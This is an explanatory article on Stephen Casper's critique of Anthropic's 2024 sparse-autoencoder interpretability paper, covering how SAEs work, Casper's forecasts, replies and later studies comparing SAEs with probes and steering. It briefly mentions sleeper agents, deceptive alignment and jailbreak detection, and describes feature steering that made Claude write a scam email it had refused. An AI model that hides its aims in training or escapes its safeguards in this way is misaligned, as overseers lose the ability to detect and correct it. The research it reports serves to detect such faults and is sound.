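# Stephen Casper's "EIS XIII" critique of Anthropic's 2024 sparse autoencoder research

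## Sparse autoencoders, the May 2024 paper and Casper's ten forecasts

"EIS XIII" is a short critique of interpretability research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, posted it online on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published the paper it discusses, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. It uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few active units, or features, from a very large set. Casper admired the experiments but argued that they had not shown SAEs to be competitive, meaning at least as good as other available methods at a useful task in a fair comparison, and that Anthropic oversold them.

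EIS stands for the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of posts in which Casper judges interpretability tools by whether they help engineers find or fix faults in a model. The series had twelve parts before this post, which is the thirteenth. Casper worked in the field himself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, lists him as a co-author at MIT, alongside Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who had both worked on the paper he criticised.

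On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the paper came out, Casper published ten forecasts of what it would and would not contain. He judged the paper against these forecasts in his post, and understanding them requires some idea of what an SAE does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Templeton and colleagues start from two hypotheses about why. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents more concepts than the list has entries by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. If both are true, it should be possible to find a large set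 of directions from which a few can be added together to reproduce the activations for any given token.

An SAE searches for that stock. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number for each feature: a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction and adds up the results (plus a constant list) to get a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to make this quantity small:

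loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The first term increases with the reconstruction error and the second with feature activity, so minimizing their sum leaves most features at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a toy model has only two activations per token, and its SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The encoder uses the same numbers as weights and adds a constant of −0.3 for the second feature and 0 for the others. On a token with activations (3, 0.2), the encoder computes 3 for the first feature, 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for the second and −1.96 for the third. Negative results become zero, which leaves (3, 0, 0). The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. With λ = 0.5, the activity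 penalty is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, for a total loss of 1.54. If the second feature had fired at 0.2, the reconstruction would have been perfect, but the penalty would have risen to 1.6, so the sparser result has the lower total loss.

The same example shows one of the method's known defects. If the first feature's activation is 2.75 instead of 3, the error grows to about 0.10 but the penalty drops to 1.375, and the total falls to about 1.48. Training therefore pushes activations below the features' true strength, a bias researchers call shrinkage.

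Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find. A linear probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations. A researcher who wants a probe for deception has to think of deception first and then collect honest and deceptive texts. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature or direction while the model runs. The direction can come from an SAE or from subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on a contrasting set. Probes and these subtraction vectors are the natural baselines for SAEs. A baseline is another method, usually one that is simpler or needs fewer resources, that researchers run on the same task for comparison.

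### What Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months earlier, the Anthropic team had extracted features from a small one-layer transformer. Many doubted that the method would work on a model of commercial size. To test this in the 2024 paper, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest SAE never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features.

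To check what a feature represented, the team looked at the texts that activated it most, and tested whether the concept was reliably present when the feature fired and whether changing the feature changed the model's output to match. For four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded roughly a thousand activations each on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored well, but weak ones matched the concept less closely. The bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The team said it had picked these four because they were easy to interpret. In a fairer test, it compared 100 features with 100 of the model's own neurons, both drawn at random, and found the features significantly more interpretable on average.

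All this measures whether a feature fires only when it should. Anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm has a more pressing need to know whether it fires every time it should. The team had little evidence of this beyond a spot check, in which the bridge feature responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The SAEs' coverage of concepts was also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough on request, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that an SAE would need around a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

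To steer the model, the team split its activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, fixed one feature at a chosen value, added the error back and ran the rest of the model. In later tests on the same model, Anthropic summarised this method as adding a constant in the feature's direction. The team typically set the value between −10 and 10 times the feature's highest activity on ordinary text. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range, and at around 100 times the maximum the output collapsed into repetition.

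When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic soon let the public talk to a model steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude, which became the best-known product of the research.

More important for Casper's critique are the features that Templeton and colleagues called safety-relevant. They reported features for security flaws and backdoors in code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and dangerous content such as biological weapons, and they steered with several of them:

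- An unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum made the model write a C program with a buffer overflow, one byte short of the memory it needed.
- A scam-email feature at ten times its maximum produced a plea for $1,000,000 where the unmodified model had refused.
- A sycophantic-praise feature at five times its maximum led Claude to hail a user as a genius for having "invented" the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

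In one case, changing a feature improved Claude's behaviour instead of making it worse. The team told Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and Claude claimed to have complied. Among the features active just before the answer, the researchers found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. This is the closest the paper comes to debugging, but it involves a single prompt, which the team had chosen because it reliably produced the fault.

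Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. They also called one example of the model's intermediate reasoning "somewhat cherry-picked". In that example, features for Kobe Bryant, the Lakers and California helped to produce the answer "Sacramento".

"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists many limitations. The SAEs were trained only on text resembling the model's pretraining data, not on images or the dialogue format in which people use Claude. The researchers had no ground truth to optimise, so they used reconstruction and sparsity as proxies for interpretability, and nobody knew how to trade one against the other. Some features may be spread across several layers, and an SAE trained on one layer cannot properly separate them. The researchers believed that shrinkage significantly harmed performance.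 They also thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

### The comparison with other methods

The paper contains a small baseline comparison, in a short passage of the main text and a longer one in the appendix. One complaint against the paper, that it had no baselines, is therefore nearly right.

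Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a feature had already worked and one or two contrasting examples had been, or would have been, enough to find the feature. They built a steering vector from the same examples by subtracting the average activations on the negative texts from those on the positive ones. They then added this vector to the model's activations, tuning its strength by hand. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the vector steered about as well as the feature. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and developing methamphetamine), only the feature gave useful steering. The team also could not interpret any of the vectors' directions from the texts that most activated them.

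The test favored SAEs, which had five wins and two draws. It included only cases where the feature had succeeded, so it could not have shown a simple vector working where a feature failed. The researchers built each vector from one or two examples per side, far fewer than people normally use for a probe or a steering vector, and judged the outputs by eye. They acknowledged most of this, writing that with more examples other methods "may be as or more effective than using features", and left a rigorous comparison to future work.

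They argued instead that an SAE has to be trained only once to yield millions of features, after which a single well-chosen prompt is often enough to find a relevant one, whereas each new probe may need its own dataset. An SAE can also reveal features that nobody thought to look for, such as the internal-conflict feature in the forgotten-word case. Both points are plausible, but the seven cases don't test them.

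A new version of the paper appeared in May 2026 with an abstract, which the original lacked. In the abstract, Templeton and colleagues name two significant limitations: their set of features is incomplete, and they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The comparison with other methods is unchanged from 2024.

### The ten forecasts

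The Manifold prediction-market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the forecasts in full. The table summarizes them and adds the verdicts Casper gave on the day the paper came out.

| | What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people look at what activates features and judge whether it seems coherent | 99% | Done |
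| 2 | Raise or lower cherry-picked features to test what they do | 95% | Done |
| 3 | Give a cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Done |
| 4 | Fine-tune a model through its SAE features and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | Not done |
| 5 | Show that a model loses unwanted abilities when its activations pass through an SAE that never saw them in training | 20% | Not done |
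| 6 | Find and fix by hand a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did contain | 25% | Not done |
| 7 | Find and fix a new bug that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | Not done |
| 8 | Detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, by how badly the SAE reconstructs them | 15% | Not done |
| 9 | Train the model to withstand disturbances applied to its SAE features | 10% | Not done |
| 10 | Make arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen by first looking at its features | 5% | Not done |

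Casper drew a line between items 3 and 4. The first three had already been done in the literature, and none would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. Several of the later items include a specific technique for SAEs to beat. For item 4 it is LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. For item 8 it is an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty, since any network that compresses activations will reconstruct unusual inputs badly.

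Item 7 would have impressed Casper most. His example was a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when some trigger appears. Catching one with an SAE trained without any examples of that misbehavior would mean that the SAE had captured something general about the model. For item 10, he proposed that researchers try to use SAEs to reproduce a random sample of edits from an earlier paper on model editing, so that they could not choose edits that favored SAEs. In the copy on Manifold, that item ends with Casper confident that SAEs "would be competitive" with existing editing methods, but a "not" is presumably missing, since the rest of the item suggests the opposite.

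Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − p points for each item it did and subtracting p points for each item it did not do, where p was his probability for that item. The total therefore equals the number of items done minus the sum of the probabilities. The ten probabilities add up to 3.74 and the paper did three items, so it scored 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. On this basis Casper wrote that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, even though the three items it did were exactly the ones he had thought more likely than not.

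Both statements are true, and a calculation from Casper's probabilities (not his own calculation) shows how they are compatible. His probabilities for the three easy items added up to 2.74 expected successes, and all three succeeded, 0.26 more than expected. He did not think any one of the seven hard items likely, but their probabilities added up to exactly one expected success, and none succeeded, one fewer than expected.

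The paper fell below Casper's average expectation, but the result was not surprising given his own probabilities. If the items were independent, those probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the seven hard items would happen. The actual outcome, items 1 to 3 and nothing else, had a 25% chance and was the most likely combination. The next most likely, the same three plus item 6, had about an 8% chance. A score of −0.74 or lower had a chance of roughly 43%. The items are surely not independent, since a team that sets out to beat one baseline will probably try others, but that would tend to make it more likely that none of the seven would happen.

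The score also depends on how strictly item 6 is read. Casper counted the safety-relevant features towards item 3 but not item 6, because the team had not shown that its fixes could compete with other ways of removing a harmful behaviour. A more lenient judge might award item 6 for the forgotten-word case, in which the researchers found a feature by inspection and used it to correct a false statement. That judge would score the paper at 4 − 3.74 = +0.26, above expectations. Because the negative score depends on Casper's requirement that fixes be competitive, it is not separate evidence that the requirement is right.

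People on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, then bet on whether at least eight of the ten accomplishments would be public by 26 May 2025, for a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. By April 2025 traders put the chance at 16%, and on 2 June the question resolved No. This is weak evidence about SAEs, because the market was small and its creator presumed that the answer was No and waited briefly for anyone to argue otherwise. The three easy items had already been achieved, so a Yes required five of the seven hard ones within a year, and the question would still have resolved No if researchers had managed four.

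## Casper's arguments against the paper, and the replies

Casper made two complaints about the paper, and they call for different evidence. The first is about what the experiments established, and the second is about how Anthropic presented them and whether it pursued this research for safety or for its reputation. *EIS XIII* covers both in about three minutes' reading, and Casper called it a curt editorial rather than a technical piece. He gave some of his reasoning only later, replying to readers' comments as scasper.

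### Whether the paper showed SAEs to be competitive

Laid out in steps, the argument about the experiments is this:

1. Interpretability will help safety only if it is useful in practice and competitive with other methods.
2. To show that a tool is competitive, researchers have to compare it with other methods on a task fixed in advance.
3. Anthropic's team chose its demonstrations after looking at the features, and made no such comparison.
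4. So the paper did not show that SAEs help safety.

Casper's conclusion is limited to what Anthropic had shown. He thought it very possible that SAEs could give researchers useful clues about a model. In the current text of *EIS XIII* (2024), he writes, "I don't think that SAE research is entirely misguided". An earlier version lacked the word "entirely", so the edit slightly weakens the reassurance. Another edit softened the criticism, since Casper now writes that Anthropic has "not applied" its techniques to practical tasks, while a reader quoted a version in which it had "failed to apply" them.

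Templeton and colleagues had already conceded something close to Casper's conclusion when they wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. Few replies disputed that conclusion, and most of the disagreement was about whether a paper of this kind should have to meet his standard.

To support this standard, Casper wrote that critics of interpretability research had been asking for practical usefulness since at least 2016, and he listed six works that did so. In engineering terms, if ordinary fine-tuning removes a harmful behaviour as well as an SAE does, and for less money, a safety team is no better off with an SAE than without one.

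Christopher Potts of Stanford rejects the idea that interpretability has been no help. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* he argues that all major innovations in the field come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, citing the long study of attention mechanisms. On this view, research can be useful even if it never produces a tool that outperforms a rival. But Potts counts free-form, ad hoc analysis as interpretability and allows that one might criticise the particular techniques developed so far, so his argument defends interpretability in general but gives little support to SAEs.

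Other readers defended the paper by arguing that its purpose was scale. One commenter on Casper's post said that nobody could have been sure how the method would behave on a large model. It might have worked worse because of the optimisations that large models require, or better because a large model has less need to pack concepts into superposition. The commenter added that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but could not test the method on a model this large. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw few innovations beyond scale, writing that the old techniques had worked well on a larger model and that none of the old problems had gone away. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, replied to Burget that scale was basically the point, and that it was "unproductive" to fault the paper for not proving interpretability useful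 if the team had never set out to do so.

The commenters were right that the scaling result had value, but Casper had not denied it. Another commenter compared his verdict to a share price, which can fall when a profitable company earns less than investors expected. Only Anthropic had the access needed to train an SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, which also meant that only Anthropic could test one against fine-tuning on that model. It had already paid for the SAEs, and a modest set of comparisons would have added little to the cost.

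One reader asked whether the steering examples were already a practical task. The reader suggested that steering with features nobody had to specify might avoid some failures of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Casper agreed that the experiments were good, and had counted them as a proof of concept when he scored his forecasts, but he still saw two problems with them.

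Casper's first argument was that Anthropic had worked "under a streetlight". The phrase comes from the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. A streetlight demonstration uses a case that researchers chose because their tool already works on it, not because the case matters. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is an obvious example, since no engineer had needed a model that describes itself as a bridge. Casper's remedy, as in his tenth forecast, was a set of edits fixed in advance. He suggested the model-editing work of Meng and colleagues. Their *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) changed single facts in a model, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They scored an edit by whether the model gave the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the question, and whether its answers about similar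 subjects stayed the same.

In an SAE version of this test, researchers might draw a hundred such facts at random before looking at any features. They would then look for features to make each edit, make the same edits by fine-tuning and other methods, and score all the results in the same way. Finding no suitable feature for an edit would count as a failure, which cannot happen in a demonstration that starts from a feature. The gaps in Anthropic's coverage of London boroughs suggest that such failures would be common, since about two in five facts in a list about boroughs would have had no obvious feature to start from.

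Casper's second objection was that Anthropic had not compared its SAE edits with any baseline. As worded, this overlooks the paper's comparison with steering vectors in seven cases, though that comparison was too lopsided to refute it. A commenter called the comparison a brief interlude in the appendix and noted that the team could easily have fixed the sycophancy feature at some value and checked whether the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark changed, but had not done so.

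Casper conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, because training an SAE takes so much computing power before it can be used for any edits. Suppose that training one takes as much as 10,000 fine-tuning runs, and that each edit afterwards takes none. If each edit would otherwise need one fine-tuning run, training the SAE saves computing power only for someone making more than 10,000 edits. The comparison therefore depends on how often the SAE will be used, which is also the basis of Anthropic's argument about training once and reusing the result. Casper replied that baselines were still needed, and he was right, because researchers can compare the quality of the edits while ignoring the computing power used in training. If SAEs do worse even with that advantage, researchers don't need to compare computing power.

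Researchers can fix a task in advance without specifying which feature to look for, so the test can still cover what SAEs are best placed to do, which is to find problems that nobody thought to specify. Casper praised an example of this, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks and colleagues used SAEs to find and reduce a gender bias in a small language model. They worked without labels separating gender from the property the model was meant to learn. This resembles real debugging, in which the people testing a model may not know what they are looking for.

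### Overselling and safety washing

Casper also criticized three sentences in the paper as motte-and-bailey claims. In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone asserts a sweeping claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. One of the sentences is "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The modest reading is that SAEs produced some interpretable features for one large model, which the team's comparison of randomly chosen features and neurons supports. The sweeping reading is that the method makes large models interpretable, but Templeton and colleagues thought they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. Another sentence describes the resulting features as "highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal", which extends what the team had shown for selected features to features in general.

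Casper also faulted the paper for leaving out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network seems to represent one simple concept only because of the examples researchers happened to look at. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated each of several neurons and directions in BERT, an early language model. For a given neuron, the sentences from one dataset would share an obvious pattern, but those from another dataset often shared a different pattern that looked just as convincing. Any one dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible sentences, so a researcher who uses only one can mistake part of what a neuron responds to for the whole.

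Anthropic's method was open to this mistake because it too began with the texts that activated a feature most. The team reduced the risk somewhat by grading weak activations as well as strong ones for four features. A quirk of one text collection also would not explain why the bridge feature responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE had trained only on text.

Other readers found problems with the weaker activations. Robert Aizi, in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, worried that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", since most of the time the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Burget would trust features only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few activations reached. A commenter on Casper's post found the opposite problem in a feature for existential risk from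 AI: some passages that were plainly about the subject barely activated it. The commenter had picked the example by hand and did not measure how common such cases were. If both problems are common, a feature is unreliable for detecting dangerous text, because a high threshold misses such text and a threshold near zero lets in a lot of irrelevant text.

Casper thought that peer review would normally catch problems like these, and noted that Anthropic does not take part in it. He also objected to the publicity, writing that with each new piece of interpretability research, the company and its employees posted the same message that they had made groundbreaking progress, the model was even more interpretable than expected, and some work remained. He believed Anthropic had orchestrated a New York Times article that ran the day the paper came out, though he found the article's comments on the limitations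 helpful.

Casper's most serious example of harm involved the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had told governments that people who favour AI safety rules often cite the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". That claim was false, and Casper wrote that the way Anthropic presented its research seemed to have led to it.

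According to a commenter who traced the passage, it appears in two documents. One is a letter to President Biden, which Andreessen Horowitz posted in November 2023 with signatures from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Yann LeCun and John Carmack, among others. The other is the firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, which it gave to a British parliamentary inquiry whose report the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published in February. Both documents came before the May 2024 paper, so neither can be a result of it. Anthropic's October 2023 study of a one-layer transformer came early enough to have influenced the letter, but the passage does not name Anthropic or any particular research. Carmack later said that he had not proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted that the claim was false.

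Readers who otherwise agreed with Casper objected to this part of the post. One pointed out that Anthropic had never called interpretability solved. Chris Olah, who led the research, spoke of many remaining challenges in the New York Times article, and the paper included doubts about whether its evaluation methods captured what matters. This reader concluded that the error was a16z's. Another thought that a16z had lied to governments, not that Anthropic's publicity had misled it.

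Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair" and said he had no disagreements. He agreed that Olah and colleagues had explained well what remained to be done. He still asked where the public's misconception had come from, and expected that sentences like the one about interpretable features for large models contributed to it. That sentence appeared months after a16z made its statements, though it may have contributed to later misconceptions. A third reader thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write so that hostile parties cannot misuse their words, but admitted that this might take more effort than it saves.

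Another commenter supported the complaint about publicity but did not blame Anthropic for a16z's claim. This commenter found the work useful but thought that others had "systematically overrated" the team's earlier research, and that the team could do something about it. The commenter argued that excess enthusiasm is especially dangerous in this field because one of its core aims is to test for subtle and dangerous failures. Some members of the team hoped to list a model's features and check that none indicated deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding other aims. The commenter thought this would probably require much more difficult technology and much more precise results. Others welcomed the attention, one because eye-catching results build excitement for interpretability research, and another because hype attracts sharp criticism that exposes weaknesses.

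Safety washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety mainly to gain reputation. Casper wrote that he was starting to wonder how far this explained the team's agenda. His evidence was that the team knew of the demand for baselines, kept publishing chosen examples, and described its work as safety research throughout. But a team that sincerely believed it first had to make the method work at scale could have done the same. The paper is also open about its limitations, which is hard to explain if the team only wanted to impress. Casper's examples of overselling are better supported than his suspicion about motives.

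### The October 2024 follow-up

Casper returned to the subject on 11 October 2024 in the next post of the series, EIS XIV. He still thought that the May paper had under-delivered and that people had somewhat overhyped it, but he now put more of the blame for false claims on "shamelessly dishonest actors" outside the field. He also sorted safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

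1. Pontification: researchers look at their results and assert an interpretation.
2. Basic science: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirm it.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: they carry out a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or on a case that suits the tool.
4. Useful engineering: they show convincingly that the tool does a useful task better than other machine-learning techniques.
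5. Net safety benefit: they show that the tool does more to reduce risk than to make AI more capable.

Casper placed Golden Gate Claude in the third tier. He called it impressive but wished Anthropic had tried to make a model unlearn something instead. He admired the gender-bias work by Marks and colleagues but put it in the same tier because it addressed a toy problem. He thought one study, by Schut and colleagues (2023), had barely reached the fourth tier. It extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to skilled players. He knew of nothing in the fifth tier, which adds a condition to his argument from May. A tool can beat every baseline and still not improve safety if companies use it mainly to build more powerful models.

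He then made eight new forecasts about what the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would do. Each required SAEs to compete with relevant baselines in a fair comparison. The probabilities added up to 1.65, an average of about 21% per item, compared with about 14% for the seven hard items in his May list. The lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that he had grown more hopeful.

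Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to the form of the forecasts. He wrote that if his team got good results on any one of the eight items, it would probably publish a paper on that item alone. The next paper might also report negative results or study SAEs for purely scientific reasons. Because the contents of "the next paper" depend on how much work a team chooses to put in one paper, Shah recommended forecasting what would happen by a given date. Casper answered that an average of 1.65 items did not seem crazy to him, but he promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. Shah's objection applies equally to the May forecasts. Part of Casper's negative score for "Scaling Monosemanticity" reflects Anthropic's choice to publish the scaling result before it had any applications to report.

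Casper also pointed readers to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had asked whether anyone would use SAEs, or a similar method, to beat the baselines on a downstream task within the next year. A downstream task is one that people can describe and score without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. Casper thought Nanda's rules described exactly what would count as a major advance. He found the forecast of 63% surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher figure. He suspected that Nanda's own team was already working on such applications, and less than six months later that team published negative results.

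## SAEs against simpler methods on known concepts

Casper had expected good news about SAEs from a Google DeepMind team that included Smith, Rajamanoharan and Nanda. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help catch a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something new. It looked for a task that it could score objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs had a plausible advantage. It chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In March 2025 the team reported that a linear probe had outperformed SAEs on this task.

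### Detecting harmful requests

The team read activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. It used 4,046 examples to train its classifiers and 1,014 to validate them. An example counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and were out-of-distribution, meaning they differed in kind from the training data. They included jailbreaks absent from training. Some only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

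The linear probe could use every number in the activations, while the SAE probes could use only a single feature, or between 2 and 50 features, that helped separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The team expected this restriction to be an advantage. They thought of harmful intent as a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and expected a good SAE to have a feature, or a small cluster of features, for each. A probe limited to a few such features would have little room to fit patterns peculiar to the training data, whereas a probe using thousands of numbers could fit many of them and would then fail on data where they were absent.

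The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the out-of-distribution examples, while single features could not fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features fit the training set and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but did worse on the out-of-distribution set. The team called this performance distinctly worse in its summary, but wrote in its detailed results that only a small gap generally remained for probes with five or more features.

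The SAEs came from DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection and had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, which may have contributed to the gap. Fine-tuning them on chats closed only about half of it. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and this probe did worse out of distribution than one trained on the original activations. Because the probe had no limit on the number of features it could use, its worse performance suggests that the SAE had discarded information.

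SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its original training data, a benefit that the final scores don't measure. When the team looked at which features best separated its two training sets, it found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, since the probe might otherwise have relied on them. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

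### The same contest on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on this study too, and it used the same Gemma model, so it is not fully independent of the first. But the researchers repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

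They designed the comparison around the choice an engineer would face. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test score. Choosing on validation data guards against the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data, since one of them may win by luck.

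With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. This was expected, because ordinary probes leave little room for improvement under such conditions. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, flipped up to half the labels, or tested the probes on data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these four conditions.

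One feature shows how a probe can fail on a different kind of data. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. The team scored classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic had offered features that work across languages as a sign of abstraction, but an engineer cannot assume that a given feature does.

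Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* had reported a better result for SAEs in October 2024. Bricken and colleagues tried to detect misuse of a model for biology, and their SAE probes slightly outperformed their baselines. They took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, which lets a classifier pick up evidence scattered across the text. For the baseline, they did the same with each individual number in the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that this makes a poor baseline, because single numbers in the activations are unlikely to mean anything.

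They tested the explanation on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes could use the whole prompt but the baseline could not, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. They then let the baseline learn which tokens to attend to, and the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. The critics did not have the single dataset that Bricken and colleagues used, so it may have been one of the minority on which SAEs win.

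Subhash and Josh, the project's two lead researchers, wrote that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard enough on a baseline. Even when an SAE feature exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, an ordinary probe also flagged mislabelled sentences. They still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this kind of inspection, and doubted that their alternative would find a misleading clue that was only the second or third most important in a dataset.

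### Steering and unlearning

SAEs can be used to control a model as well as to detect concepts. The largest comparison of methods for control is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Christopher Potts, who defends interpretability against its sceptics, was one of the researchers. *AxBench* tested 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. It took the concepts from published labels for the SAEs' own features, so the SAEs nominally had a feature for every concept. Methods that learn from examples received 144 per concept, written cheaply by another language model.

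For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades. This is 0 if any grade is 0, so a fluent answer about a bridge scores 0 if it ignores the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
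| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE feature. Subtracting average activations, which had done worse than SAEs in Anthropic's seven cases, now did better at both tasks. Anthropic had built its vectors from one or two examples per side, which may well explain the reversal. But SAE features steered better than linear probes, which means a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and poor for producing it.

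Comparing the two SAE rows suggests that poor labels hurt detection. When the researchers chose features using the labelled examples instead of the published feature labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. So the SAEs often had a suitable feature, but its label was wrong or belonged to another feature. Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' results. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

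Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that choosing features differently does help steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag each post by topic. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, kept the 50 best matches that passed some further checks, and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

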